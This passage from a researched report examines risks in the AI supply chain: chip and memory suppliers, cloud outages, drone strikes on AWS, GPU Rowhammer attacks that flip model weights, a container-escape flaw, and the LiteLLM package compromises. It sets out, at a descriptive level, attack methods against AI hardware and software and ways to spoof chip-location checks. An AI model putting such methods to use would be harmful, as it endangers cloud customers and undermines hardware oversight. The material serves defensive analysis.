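An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies that feed it data. SK Hynix earned 50 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. Samsung's share had been only 21 per cent a quarter earlier. It gained share with a new generation of HBM, which it took the risk of making with a newer process than its rivals used. Large buyers can therefore shift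 orders among the three suppliers within months, but replacing one of them would be much harder. If SK Hynix stopped production, the other two would have to double their output to make up for it. Chinese memory makers might become a fourth supplier, but they are two generations behind, according to Epoch AI.

Packaging connects the memory to the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, through thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. If each of these ten parts had a 1 per cent chance of failing during assembly, about 10 per cent of the packages would fail. If the chance were 5 per cent, about 40 per cent would fail, and each failure can waste nine good parts. TSMC makes the dies and also does much of the packaging, so a buyer that loses access to TSMC loses both steps. A rival packager needs specialised equipment and time to reduce its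 failure rate, but it doesn't need ASML's most advanced machines.

Companies such as Foxconn then fit the packages onto circuit boards and build them into racks with power, cooling and network cables. A fault in the cooling or wiring can idle a whole rack, so the work takes skill, but several firms already do it on a large scale. This is the easiest step to move, and firms with spare factory space can take over an order in months.

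TSMC's gross margin was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Park's report on the quarter's results. Supply-chain sources told Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, that the company is becoming more open about using the bargaining power that its technology and scale give it with customers.

### If the factories stopped

Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If production of AI chips ended today and none of the existing ones wore out, every current service could continue. But after seven months the world would have only about half the capacity it would have had at that growth rate, and after a year about 30 per cent. Customers would face rising prices, waiting lists and delayed models long before an outage.

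A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island is the worst case because it would disrupt several production steps at once. Factories abroad help only if the later steps are abroad too, and the first AI chips from TSMC's Arizona plant still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Earthquakes are much more common, but the damage so far has been modest. One in southern Taiwan in January 2025 cost TSMC an estimated NT$5.3 billion, mostly in spoiled wafers, which was under 1 per cent of its revenue that quarter. An earthquake that wrecked the buildings could cost far more, and past losses are weak evidence of how likely that is.

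Materials have caused fewer problems than their small number of suppliers would suggest. Two Ukrainian companies made roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas that some lithography lasers need, and both stopped production when Russia invaded in 2022. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene closed the mines around Spruce Pine in North Carolina, which supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. Chipmakers got through both disruptions by using stockpiles and other suppliers. They use small quantities of these materials, so months of supply fit in a warehouse, but buyers can't stockpile next year's accelerators because they haven't been made yet.

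In 2026, demand alone was enough to exhaust supply. Su reports that AI chips kept TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines full in the second quarter, while memory of all kinds was short. When production lines are full, rivals can't replace the output of a factory that closes. Governments can also stop deliveries through export controls.

### Malware, stolen secrets and faulty memory

Malware can stop chip production without physically damaging a factory. In August 2018, TSMC staff connected a new machine to the company's network without first checking it for malware. A variant of WannaCry spread from it to other machines and stopped production at several plants, some of them for about three days. TSMC initially expected to lose about 3 per cent of that quarter's revenue. Nothing suggests that the malware altered any chips. It arrived on equipment from a supplier, which shows that chipmakers can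 also face cyber risks from their own suppliers.

Secrets can also leak through suppliers. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC engineers over the theft of information about its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. One of them had gone to work for Tokyo Electron, which sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. Such information could save a competitor some experiments, but the competitor would still need ASML's machines and engineers experienced in running the process.

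A hardware flaw is harder to deal with than either, because it can be present in every unit of a product and the manufacturer can't simply send out a new version of the silicon. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated one such flaw on Nvidia's A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out. The GPU's memory stores bits as tiny electric charges arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or back. Researchers had known of this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for a decade, but nobody had produced it in the memory of a separate graphics card.

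The researchers caused eight bit flips in the parts of the memory they tested. They stored a model's weights in a common 16-bit format, which represents a number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and overwhelms the effect of the weights around it. One flip was enough to cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 per cent.

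The attack worked only if the attacker could run programs on the same GPU as the victim, both users' data was in the same section of memory, and a safeguard called error correction was off. Nvidia recommended turning error correction on, which somewhat reduces speed and available memory. The five models were older image classifiers, so the result doesn't show how the attack would affect a large language model.

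That advice held for about a year, until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described a more intense form of the attack, tested on four Nvidia workstation GPUs of the same generation. With error correction off, the attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the earlier work. Error correction on these cards repairs one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two, but can miss three. The paper reports 387 double flips and two triple flips.

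With error correction on, the A6000 hit an error it couldn't repair about once an hour. Each of these errors stops the GPU until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system, so an attacker could disable the card up to a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues also took control of the whole computer. They told Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in April 2026, and delayed publication until Nvidia had time to prepare a security notice.

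All four cards had the weakness, which makes them a good example of a common-cause failure, though the worst had about five times as many bit flips as the best. On the three cards that the researchers rented, the cloud provider offered no way to turn error correction on, so even a customer who knew about the problem couldn't have applied Nvidia's fix. Both experiments used GDDR6 memory, while the accelerators that train the largest models use HBM, so the findings don't show that those accelerators are vulnerable to the same attack. Cloud providers can reduce the danger by not letting strangers share a GPU, as long as the software that separates customers has no flaws.

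### The dispute over built-in controls

Governments also worry about features that chip designers might add on purpose. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor". Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for chips that report their location, and to claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and argued against adding any because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. China has published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

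The American proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, in order to catch smuggling, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The bill leaves the method open, but one candidate relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

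If someone extracts the key from a smuggled chip, a different chip near the server could answer the timing checks in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as the main security problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the record of hardware security features mixed at best, and notes that most AI chips don't seem to have been tested by leading outside experts. Timing checks also can't detect a diversion while a chip is in transit, before anyone has switched it on.

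Supporters can answer Nvidia that checking a chip's location does not require controlling the chip. A timing check does not need access to a customer's data or the ability to turn anything off, so if it were broken, smugglers could get through but honest customers' chips would keep running. The manufacturer might be able to add the check by updating the firmware, the basic software built into the chip. A separate device attached to each accelerator would take perhaps one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. The check would not be the first dependency that customers share, since they already have to trust the firmware updates that Nvidia approves.

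Nvidia's objection is much stronger when applied to remote disabling, because a thief who got hold of the shutdown command could stop every chip that obeys it at once. It may also be hard to keep measuring separate from controlling. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its calculations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to add logic that would enforce a maximum set by a licence. A foreign buyer has to consider how a later update could change a chip's current capabilities.

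### Huawei as an alternative

Chinese companies have a strong reason to want another supplier, and Huawei is the leading candidate. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power would equal that of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or about 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, attribute much of the gap to export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls because three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

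Huawei also relies on foreign suppliers. When engineers took apart its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled foreign parts and smuggled in more. Epoch AI estimates that the remaining stock and smuggled memory will go into roughly half a million Huawei chips in 2026, and that half of Huawei's chips that year will use slower memory instead of HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

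In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the computing power of the Huawei chips in one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, because a building's cooling capacity limits how much power its computers can use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably inside. Three buildings seemed to be running, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together, these chips have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

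Huawei's Horinger site had about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page put that data centre at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers the ratio to 5.5 per cent. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, but even the top of its range is below a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

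Horinger shows that Huawei can run a large AI data centre, but nearly all its chips are the model that relied on parts from Taiwan and South Korea, so it is poor evidence that China could manage without those parts. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that the model developer Z.ai has partly switched on a much bigger site that uses only Chinese-made chips. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so most of Z.ai's planned capacity is probably not yet in use.

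DeepSeek provides better evidence about Huawei's newer chips. On 1 December 2026 it released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek says the system already handles large-scale user traffic. On the Ascend 950DT, the model typically starts to answer in 277 milliseconds and then produces about 138 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). This is fast enough for a commercial chatbot. Epoch AI thinks most 950DTs made in 2026 contain Chinese memory.

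The quick start is possible largely because the system reuses earlier work. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed 97.2 per cent of them for earlier requests and kept the results, so it had to process only about 2,800 new ones. A user who submitted a long document that the system hadn't processed before would wait longer. DeepSeek's figures also don't show what share of its traffic runs on Huawei chips, and they concern answering requests, which is less demanding than training a new model.

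The same DeepSeek software also runs on Nvidia's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026), so the company can move work between Nvidia and Huawei chips as supplies change. Buyers outside China have less choice. Shilov reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026), that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it can't make enough for its customers at home.

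## Data centres and cloud platforms

Many companies that depend on accelerators rent them from a cloud provider instead of buying them. They rent by the hour or for several years, and also get ordinary computers, disks and network connections from the provider. A large model developer typically rents whole servers and installs its own software. A smaller company might use a service such as Amazon Bedrock, which runs models from several developers and charges for each request. Amazon then supplies both the computers and access to the model.

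Beneath all of these products lie services that the provider's customers share:

| Shared service | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming (DNS) | Turns a name into a machine's numerical address | Working programs can't find each other |
| Identity | Checks who is asking and what they may do | Staff and programs can't log in |
| Storage | Keeps documents, conversations and weights | A new server has no model to load |
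| Traffic routing | Spreads requests over servers and avoids broken ones | Requests reach servers that can't answer |

A hospital's chatbot and a bank's fraud detector may come from different companies and still use all four from the same provider.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centres into regions, such as Northern Virginia, and divides each region into availability zones. These are separate sites that back each other up if one has a fire or loses power, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. This backup requires spare capacity, which costs money. If three zones each carry a third of a product's traffic and one fails, the other two must carry half each, so every zone needs room for 50 per cent more than its usual load. Zones offer little protection when a service that covers the whole region fails.

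### Who owns the computers

In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon received about 29 per cent of global spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group. If many small providers shared the rest, the effective number of suppliers was about seven, compared with 1.9 in contract chipmaking. But that number doesn't account for the difficulty of switching clouds. Programs written for one provider's databases and identity system need changes to work with another's.

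These figures cover ordinary computing as well as AI, and leave out the accelerators that companies such as Meta use for their own products. Cloud companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they own, so each firm's share of AI capacity is much harder to establish. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China had about 15 per cent. Its list covered only a small part of the world's total.

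No single data centre holds much of the world's AI computing power. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has only about 6 per cent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 alone. Losing it would be a disaster for the companies that use it, but most of the industry would carry on. A software fault can do wider damage because the same program often runs at many sites.

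### From an empty record to a 14-hour outage

On the night of 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find the address of DynamoDB, a database that customers rent and that AWS's own services use to keep track of their work. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to two copies of one program running at different speeds.

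A program regularly produced plans listing the machines that should receive requests for the database. Three copies of a second program, in different zones, applied these plans. Before starting work, each copy checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. That night one copy passed the check but then ran unusually slowly, and another copy installed a much newer plan while the first was still working. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other copy deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use, which left the database's address record empty. AWS had set up three copies so that the address system would survive a failure, but this fault could occur only with more than one copy running.

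The record became empty at 23:48 Pacific time. The software couldn't repair it, so engineers did so by hand, and customers could reach the database again by 02:40. The outage went on for almost twelve more hours because other services had fallen behind:

- **Starting servers.** A control system has to renew its hold on each physical machine every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. When the database came back, so many renewals were waiting that they expired before the system could finish them, and it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system, and by 05:28 it had control of all the machines.
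- **Connecting them.** New servers could then start, but the system that connects them to the network had its own backlog. It took until 10:36 to catch up.
- **Routing traffic.** Automatic checks on servers that were not yet connected kept failing, and the routing system removed working capacity as a result. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 09:36.

AWS counts the disruption as lasting 14 and a half hours, from when the record became empty until 14:20. The database was unreachable for only about a fifth of that time, but some customers' data-analysis systems stayed unavailable until as late as 04:05 the next morning.

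Servers that were already running kept working throughout the AWS outage, so the customers most at risk were those that needed to start new ones or relied on the affected services. Perplexity, an AI search company, was among the companies that blamed AWS for their own outages.

Some of the effects reached other regions. For an hour and a half, users of AWS's Redshift data-analysis service anywhere in the world couldn't run queries with one common kind of login, because Redshift looked up their permissions in Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because a system that held account details was sending it invalid data. AWS had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to send invalid data.

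Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. InfoQ (2025) describes engineers debating afterwards whether to spread systems over several regions or leave the public cloud. Northern Virginia had an hours-long failure four years earlier that also began with naming errors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

AWS turned off the faulty naming software worldwide until a fix was ready, and set out to limit how much capacity the routing system can remove at once. But in November 2026 its Tokyo region had a milder failure with some of the same features. AWS (2026) reports in its public incident log that customers had trouble starting servers for three hours, and that new servers then had connection problems for almost three more. Most of the problems were in one zone, and existing servers kept running.

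### When two chatbots fail together

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. It delivers pages, blocks floods of malicious traffic and tries to tell people from bots. On 18 November 2025 much of the network stopped passing traffic, and the companies affected included X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring business. The models themselves were probably working normally, but an office that paid for Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both at once because OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on Cloudflare.

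Cloudflare (2025) traced the crash to a change by its own engineers, not to an attacker. At 11:05 UTC they changed the permissions on a database that helped produce a file for the company's bot detector, which is a machine-learning model. The file lists the traits the model uses, and after the change it contained duplicates. The software had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit and the software crashed. Cloudflare sent the file quickly to its whole network, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty file, because attackers change their methods quickly.

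Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes. At first only some were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's computers, went down by coincidence. Measurements by ThousandEyes showed that the network connections were working but Cloudflare's servers were returning errors. Staff replaced the file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

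Customers might not have been able to route visitors around Cloudflare during the outage. Cloudflare's login page uses its test for telling people from bots, which was down, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings. Customers who bypassed Cloudflare would also have lost its protection. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask themselves afterwards, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services and whether those workarounds were still in place.

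When a network provider fails, switching to another chatbot helps only if that chatbot reaches its users through a different network. Buyers can often check this in a website's public address records, which usually show who handles its traffic. An open-weight model running on an office's own computers would also keep working.

### Drone strikes on Gulf data centres

At about 16:30 local time on 1 March 2026, an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates was hit and caught fire. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. Iran said it had targeted Amazon's cloud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article cites the Uptime Institute as calling this the first confirmed military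 attack on a cloud provider of that size.

AWS's main storage service survived the loss of one of the UAE region's three zones, as designed, but began to fail when a second zone lost power. The two losses were about 17 hours apart according to AWS's log, although TeleGeography describes them as simultaneous. During those hours AWS was recommending the region's other zones as well as other regions, so a customer who moved to the zone that failed second would have had to move again.

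If three zones were each down 1 per cent of the time and failed independently, two or more would be down together only about 0.03 per cent of the time. That calculation is useless in a war, because the same enemy can attack all three.

*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. AWS's list of disrupted services in both countries includes Bedrock and SageMaker, which customers use to build and run their own models.

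AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. This was difficult at first because the tools for managing the move were also failing. AWS changed its storage software to work with the remaining infrastructure, and by 3 March customers in the UAE could save new files and read them back. Many older files in the damaged buildings were still inaccessible. Even before the second zone failed, so many customers were moving to the healthy zones that new servers took longer to start. A rush for accelerators could be worse, since suppliers have few to spare.

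In Bahrain, only one zone was damaged in March. Most customers followed AWS's advice to leave before a second zone failed in April, which made the whole region unavailable. Amazon reported that many were already running their applications elsewhere. Others depended on AWS through another supplier. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* told customers of its database service that workloads in Bahrain could not be moved or restored from backups there, and that data held only in Bahrain had no recovery options.

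On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain, or only in the first UAE zone to be hit. A widely sold model survives such a loss because copies exist in other regions, but a company's own adapted model, or the documents its chatbot searches, might exist in only one place. Laws that require data to stay in a country make this more likely, especially if the provider has only one region there.

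### Customers who share a machine

Cloud providers often put several customers on one machine and rely on software to keep them apart. They can give each customer a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. They can instead use containers, which package a program with the files it needs but share the operating system of the host, the machine they run on. Containers start faster and use less memory than virtual machines, but a flaw in the shared parts can let a program escape its container.

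The Nvidia Container Toolkit lets containers use Nvidia GPUs. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. The toolkit carries out some set-up steps with full rights over the host, and a malicious container could interfere with these steps and take control of the whole machine. An attacker could then read or alter other customers' data and models on it. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News (2025).

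Wiz describes the toolkit as the backbone of many AI services at all the major cloud providers. Amazon was among the companies that had to issue a corrected version to users of its own software (AWS, 2025). The cloud market may have an effective number of seven suppliers, but the number for this component is close to one, so a customer who switched clouds could encounter the same flaw.

TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) points out that the danger was greatest at services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. If a provider also gives each customer a separate virtual machine, someone who escapes from a container is still confined to their own virtual machine. The fact that a cloud used the toolkit therefore doesn't prove that one customer could have reached another's data.

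Wiz researchers showed that an attack using the flaw could work at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. This made the flaw a demonstrated weakness, whereas a known attack requires evidence that somebody has used a weakness against a real victim. In the flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none" and the potential technical impact as "total". CISA made that assessment the day after the flaw became public, so it can't rule out later attacks, and a careful intruder might leave no trace. Providers should fix a demonstrated weakness quickly, but the demonstration doesn't show how often criminals break out of containers.

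### Are large clouds safer?

Cloud companies argue that they can protect computers better than most of their customers could. They can afford more guards, generators and security engineers, but there is little data for a fair comparison of the results.

A product that was down from the start of the Northern Virginia disruption until 14:20 the next day would have lost 14 and a half hours, or about 0.17 per cent of the year. A company running its own single server would lose more time if the server broke on a Friday evening and nobody repaired it until Monday. Small companies rarely publish their outages, so nobody knows how typical that is. Cloud outage records are also incomplete, as AWS promises a public summary only for failures with broad and significant effects, and only once the problem is over.

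A large provider can help its customers withstand local failures. In May 2026 one of AWS's zones in Northern Virginia had a heat and power failure. ScyllaDB (2026), which runs databases there for other companies, replaced a small number of machines and reported no data loss or effect on customers. A company with a single server room would probably have gone offline. In the Gulf, a server in an office basement would have been a less attractive target than an Amazon data centre, but its owner would have had no other region to move to.

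Break-ins show a similar trade-off. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of servers that organisations ran themselves. The flaws did not affect Microsoft's cloud version. But in 2023, hackers linked to China used one stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. All of them relied on Microsoft to protect that key. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

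For a small company without security staff, a large cloud is probably the safer choice, as long as the company keeps a backup in another region. The case for relying on a large cloud is weaker for a whole industry, because one failure can reach thousands of companies at once. British financial regulators have gained powers over critical suppliers for this reason, as Shelby describes.

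## Shared software for building and running AI

A company that rents accelerators from three clouds may run the same free software on all of them. Many tools for training and running models are open source, meaning that their code is published and anyone can use, copy or change it. One flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit affected services at all the major clouds. Similarly, one malicious update to a popular tool can reach thousands of companies before anybody notices.

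### How a program collects its parts

Suppose a company writes a chatbot in Python, the main programming language of AI. It names an existing package as a dependency rather than writing its own code to connect to model developers' services. An installer downloads that package, then the packages it depends on, then the packages those depend on, and so on, so the company may end up with dozens after choosing one. Most of them come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a free public store run by the non-profit Python Software Foundation.

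If a project lists a package without a version, the installer normally takes the newest version. Developers can instead pin an exact version. They can also use a lock file, which records a fingerprint of every file so that the installer rejects any file altered since then.

Publishing is also automatic. Developers keep their source code in a repository, usually on the website GitHub. When they approve a new version, a release system tests it, scans it for known flaws, builds a package and uploads it to PyPI. The upload requires a token, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who steals the token can publish an update in the project's name.

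*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that together cover an AI system from collecting data to answering users. All have documented use in real products. The projects name 4,664 direct dependencies, or about 97 each. Including the dependencies of those dependencies, and so on, gives 11,508 packages. The whole collection has about 392 million lines of code, which would take one person working full time about 54 years to read at one line a second.

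With so many packages, even rare attacks add up. If each package had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a malicious release in a given year, the chance of at least one among n packages would be

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

This is about 10 per cent for 1,000 packages and 68 per cent for 11,508. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, and few companies would use all 48 projects at once. The count also gives a tiny helper package the same weight as PyTorch, the leading software for training models.

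A malicious release harms only people who install it before somebody removes it. If it is available for two and a half hours, a programmer who installs the newest packages once a week, at a random time, has a 1.5 per cent chance of getting it, while a release system that installs them every hour is certain to get it.

### The scanner that exposed LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that translates a program's requests into the form that each of more than 100 AI models requires. Companies use it to switch model developers without rewriting their programs. This makes them less dependent on any one developer, but it also makes them dependent on LiteLLM. The tool needs a company's key for every developer whose models the company uses, so someone who breaks into it may get all the keys. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of the cloud environments in its data contained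 LiteLLM.

In March 2026 attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used a token it had stolen three weeks earlier to put malicious code into 76 of the 77 versions of a component that runs Trivy inside release systems (Akamai, 2026).

LiteLLM's release system ran the Trivy scanner without pinning a version, so it picked up the malicious code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), whose company built the system, name two other weaknesses in *Security Townhall Updates*. All the system's steps shared one environment, which contained long-lasting tokens for publishing new versions. The scanner could read those tokens even though it didn't need them. On 24 March the attackers used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without changing its source code.

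The malware searched for passwords and keys to cloud accounts, databases and other servers, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In the second version, it ran every time Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. The research company FutureSearch noticed the malware because a bug made it keep starting new copies of itself until one of the company's computers crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a code editor add-on had pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency, without anyone asking for it.

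LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, and many news reports repeated this figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, split almost equally between the wait for a first report and the time PyPI then took to block the package. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI did the blocking and because the figure fits the number of downloads. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally has at most 20 million installations a week, or about 2,000 a minute, so 40 minutes would allow only about 80,000 downloads even if every installer had fetched a malicious version. The 119,000 downloads are between 40 and 50 per cent of the usual number for two and a half hours, and PyPI infers that this share of installations had not pinned a version.

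The official LiteLLM container image used pinned packages and did not contain the malware, so users who installed LiteLLM that way were safe.

### Estimated exposure and confirmed breaches

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims because one company's release system can download the same package hundreds of times in a morning. In August 2026, two security companies tried to count organisations instead. Hudson Rock (2026) obtained an archive of stolen data containing 433,909 files and linked 118,829 records from automated build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, an average of about 48 records per domain.

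CloudSEK reported that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 release pipelines. According to SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), CloudSEK's list includes Nvidia, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group. The pipeline figure nearly matches the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, so CloudSEK may have been counting files.

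CloudSEK describes both totals as reconstructed exposure and warns that they don't prove a break-in at every organisation listed. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the data came from captured files and confidential sources, not from the organisations themselves. Another security company, SOCRadar, thinks most of the organisations lost their data earlier, probably through Trivy. The figure of 2,500 is therefore best read as an estimate of how many organisations the wider campaign exposed. Confirming a breach, like the one at the data contractor Mercor, requires evidence from the victim's own systems.

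The list may also be missing some victims. GitGuardian (2026) notes that many of the stolen records contain no email address, domain or machine name, so nobody can warn their owners. Other organisations were warned late. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports Wiz's finding that attackers were testing stolen secrets as little as 24 hours after taking them. The two lists came out almost five months later.

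### The key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March. It separated the steps, began replacing long-lived tokens with short-lived ones, and started signing its container images. These were sensible responses to the first attack, but they offered little protection against someone who controlled the accounts used to manage the system.

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository without realising it contained the master key to an internal tool. Colleagues soon spotted the mistake, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation. But nobody cancelled the master key, according to the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after it was exposed.

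The internal tool ran AI agents that wrote code and submitted it to GitHub repositories. The agents needed a GitHub token, and somebody had given the tool one that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub treated the token as having already passed the second login check, so the attacker didn't have to pass it. The attacker now controlled every LiteLLM repository. A token that could only propose changes to a few repositories would have been enough for the agents and far less useful to the attacker.

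The attacker then stole the tokens of two engineers and tried to make the release system build LiteLLM from a malicious repository. Nobody approved that change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restriction. Normally an engineer had to start each release, and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so that any two engineers could release a version. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, but at a greater risk of being noticed.

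LiteLLM's own system built and signed the malicious version of 21 October, so the signature was genuine even though the contents weren't safe.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Compromised scanner | Exposed key, never revoked |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container images | Safe | Malicious for about 2 hours 40 minutes |
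| Stolen keys first tested | As little as 24 hours after the theft | About 4.5 hours after the upload |

The October downloads averaged about 480 a minute, compared with 780 in March. The drop may be because more users pinned their versions after the first attack, but the March count comes from PyPI and the October count from Wiz, and the two may count downloads differently.

The October malware also stole more than the first, including passwords saved in web browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, and the model developers' keys in LiteLLM's own database, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. The official container images had been the safe choice in March, but this time users could get the malware from an image labelled "stable". LiteLLM reports that customers with the private enterprise version were not affected.

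LiteLLM's staff noticed the malicious release about 80 minutes after it appeared and had it blocked on PyPI within half an hour. The container images stayed up for almost another hour because only a few people had access to them, and colleagues had to wake those people. Limiting access makes it harder to tamper with an image, but leaves fewer people who can remove a bad one.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the attacker tested which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon logins. Criminals can use such accounts to run models and leave the victim with the bill. The tests began less than three hours after PyPI blocked the package, so a company that removed the malware that evening but waited until morning to change its keys may have been too late. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed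 a breach.

### Flaws that spread by copying

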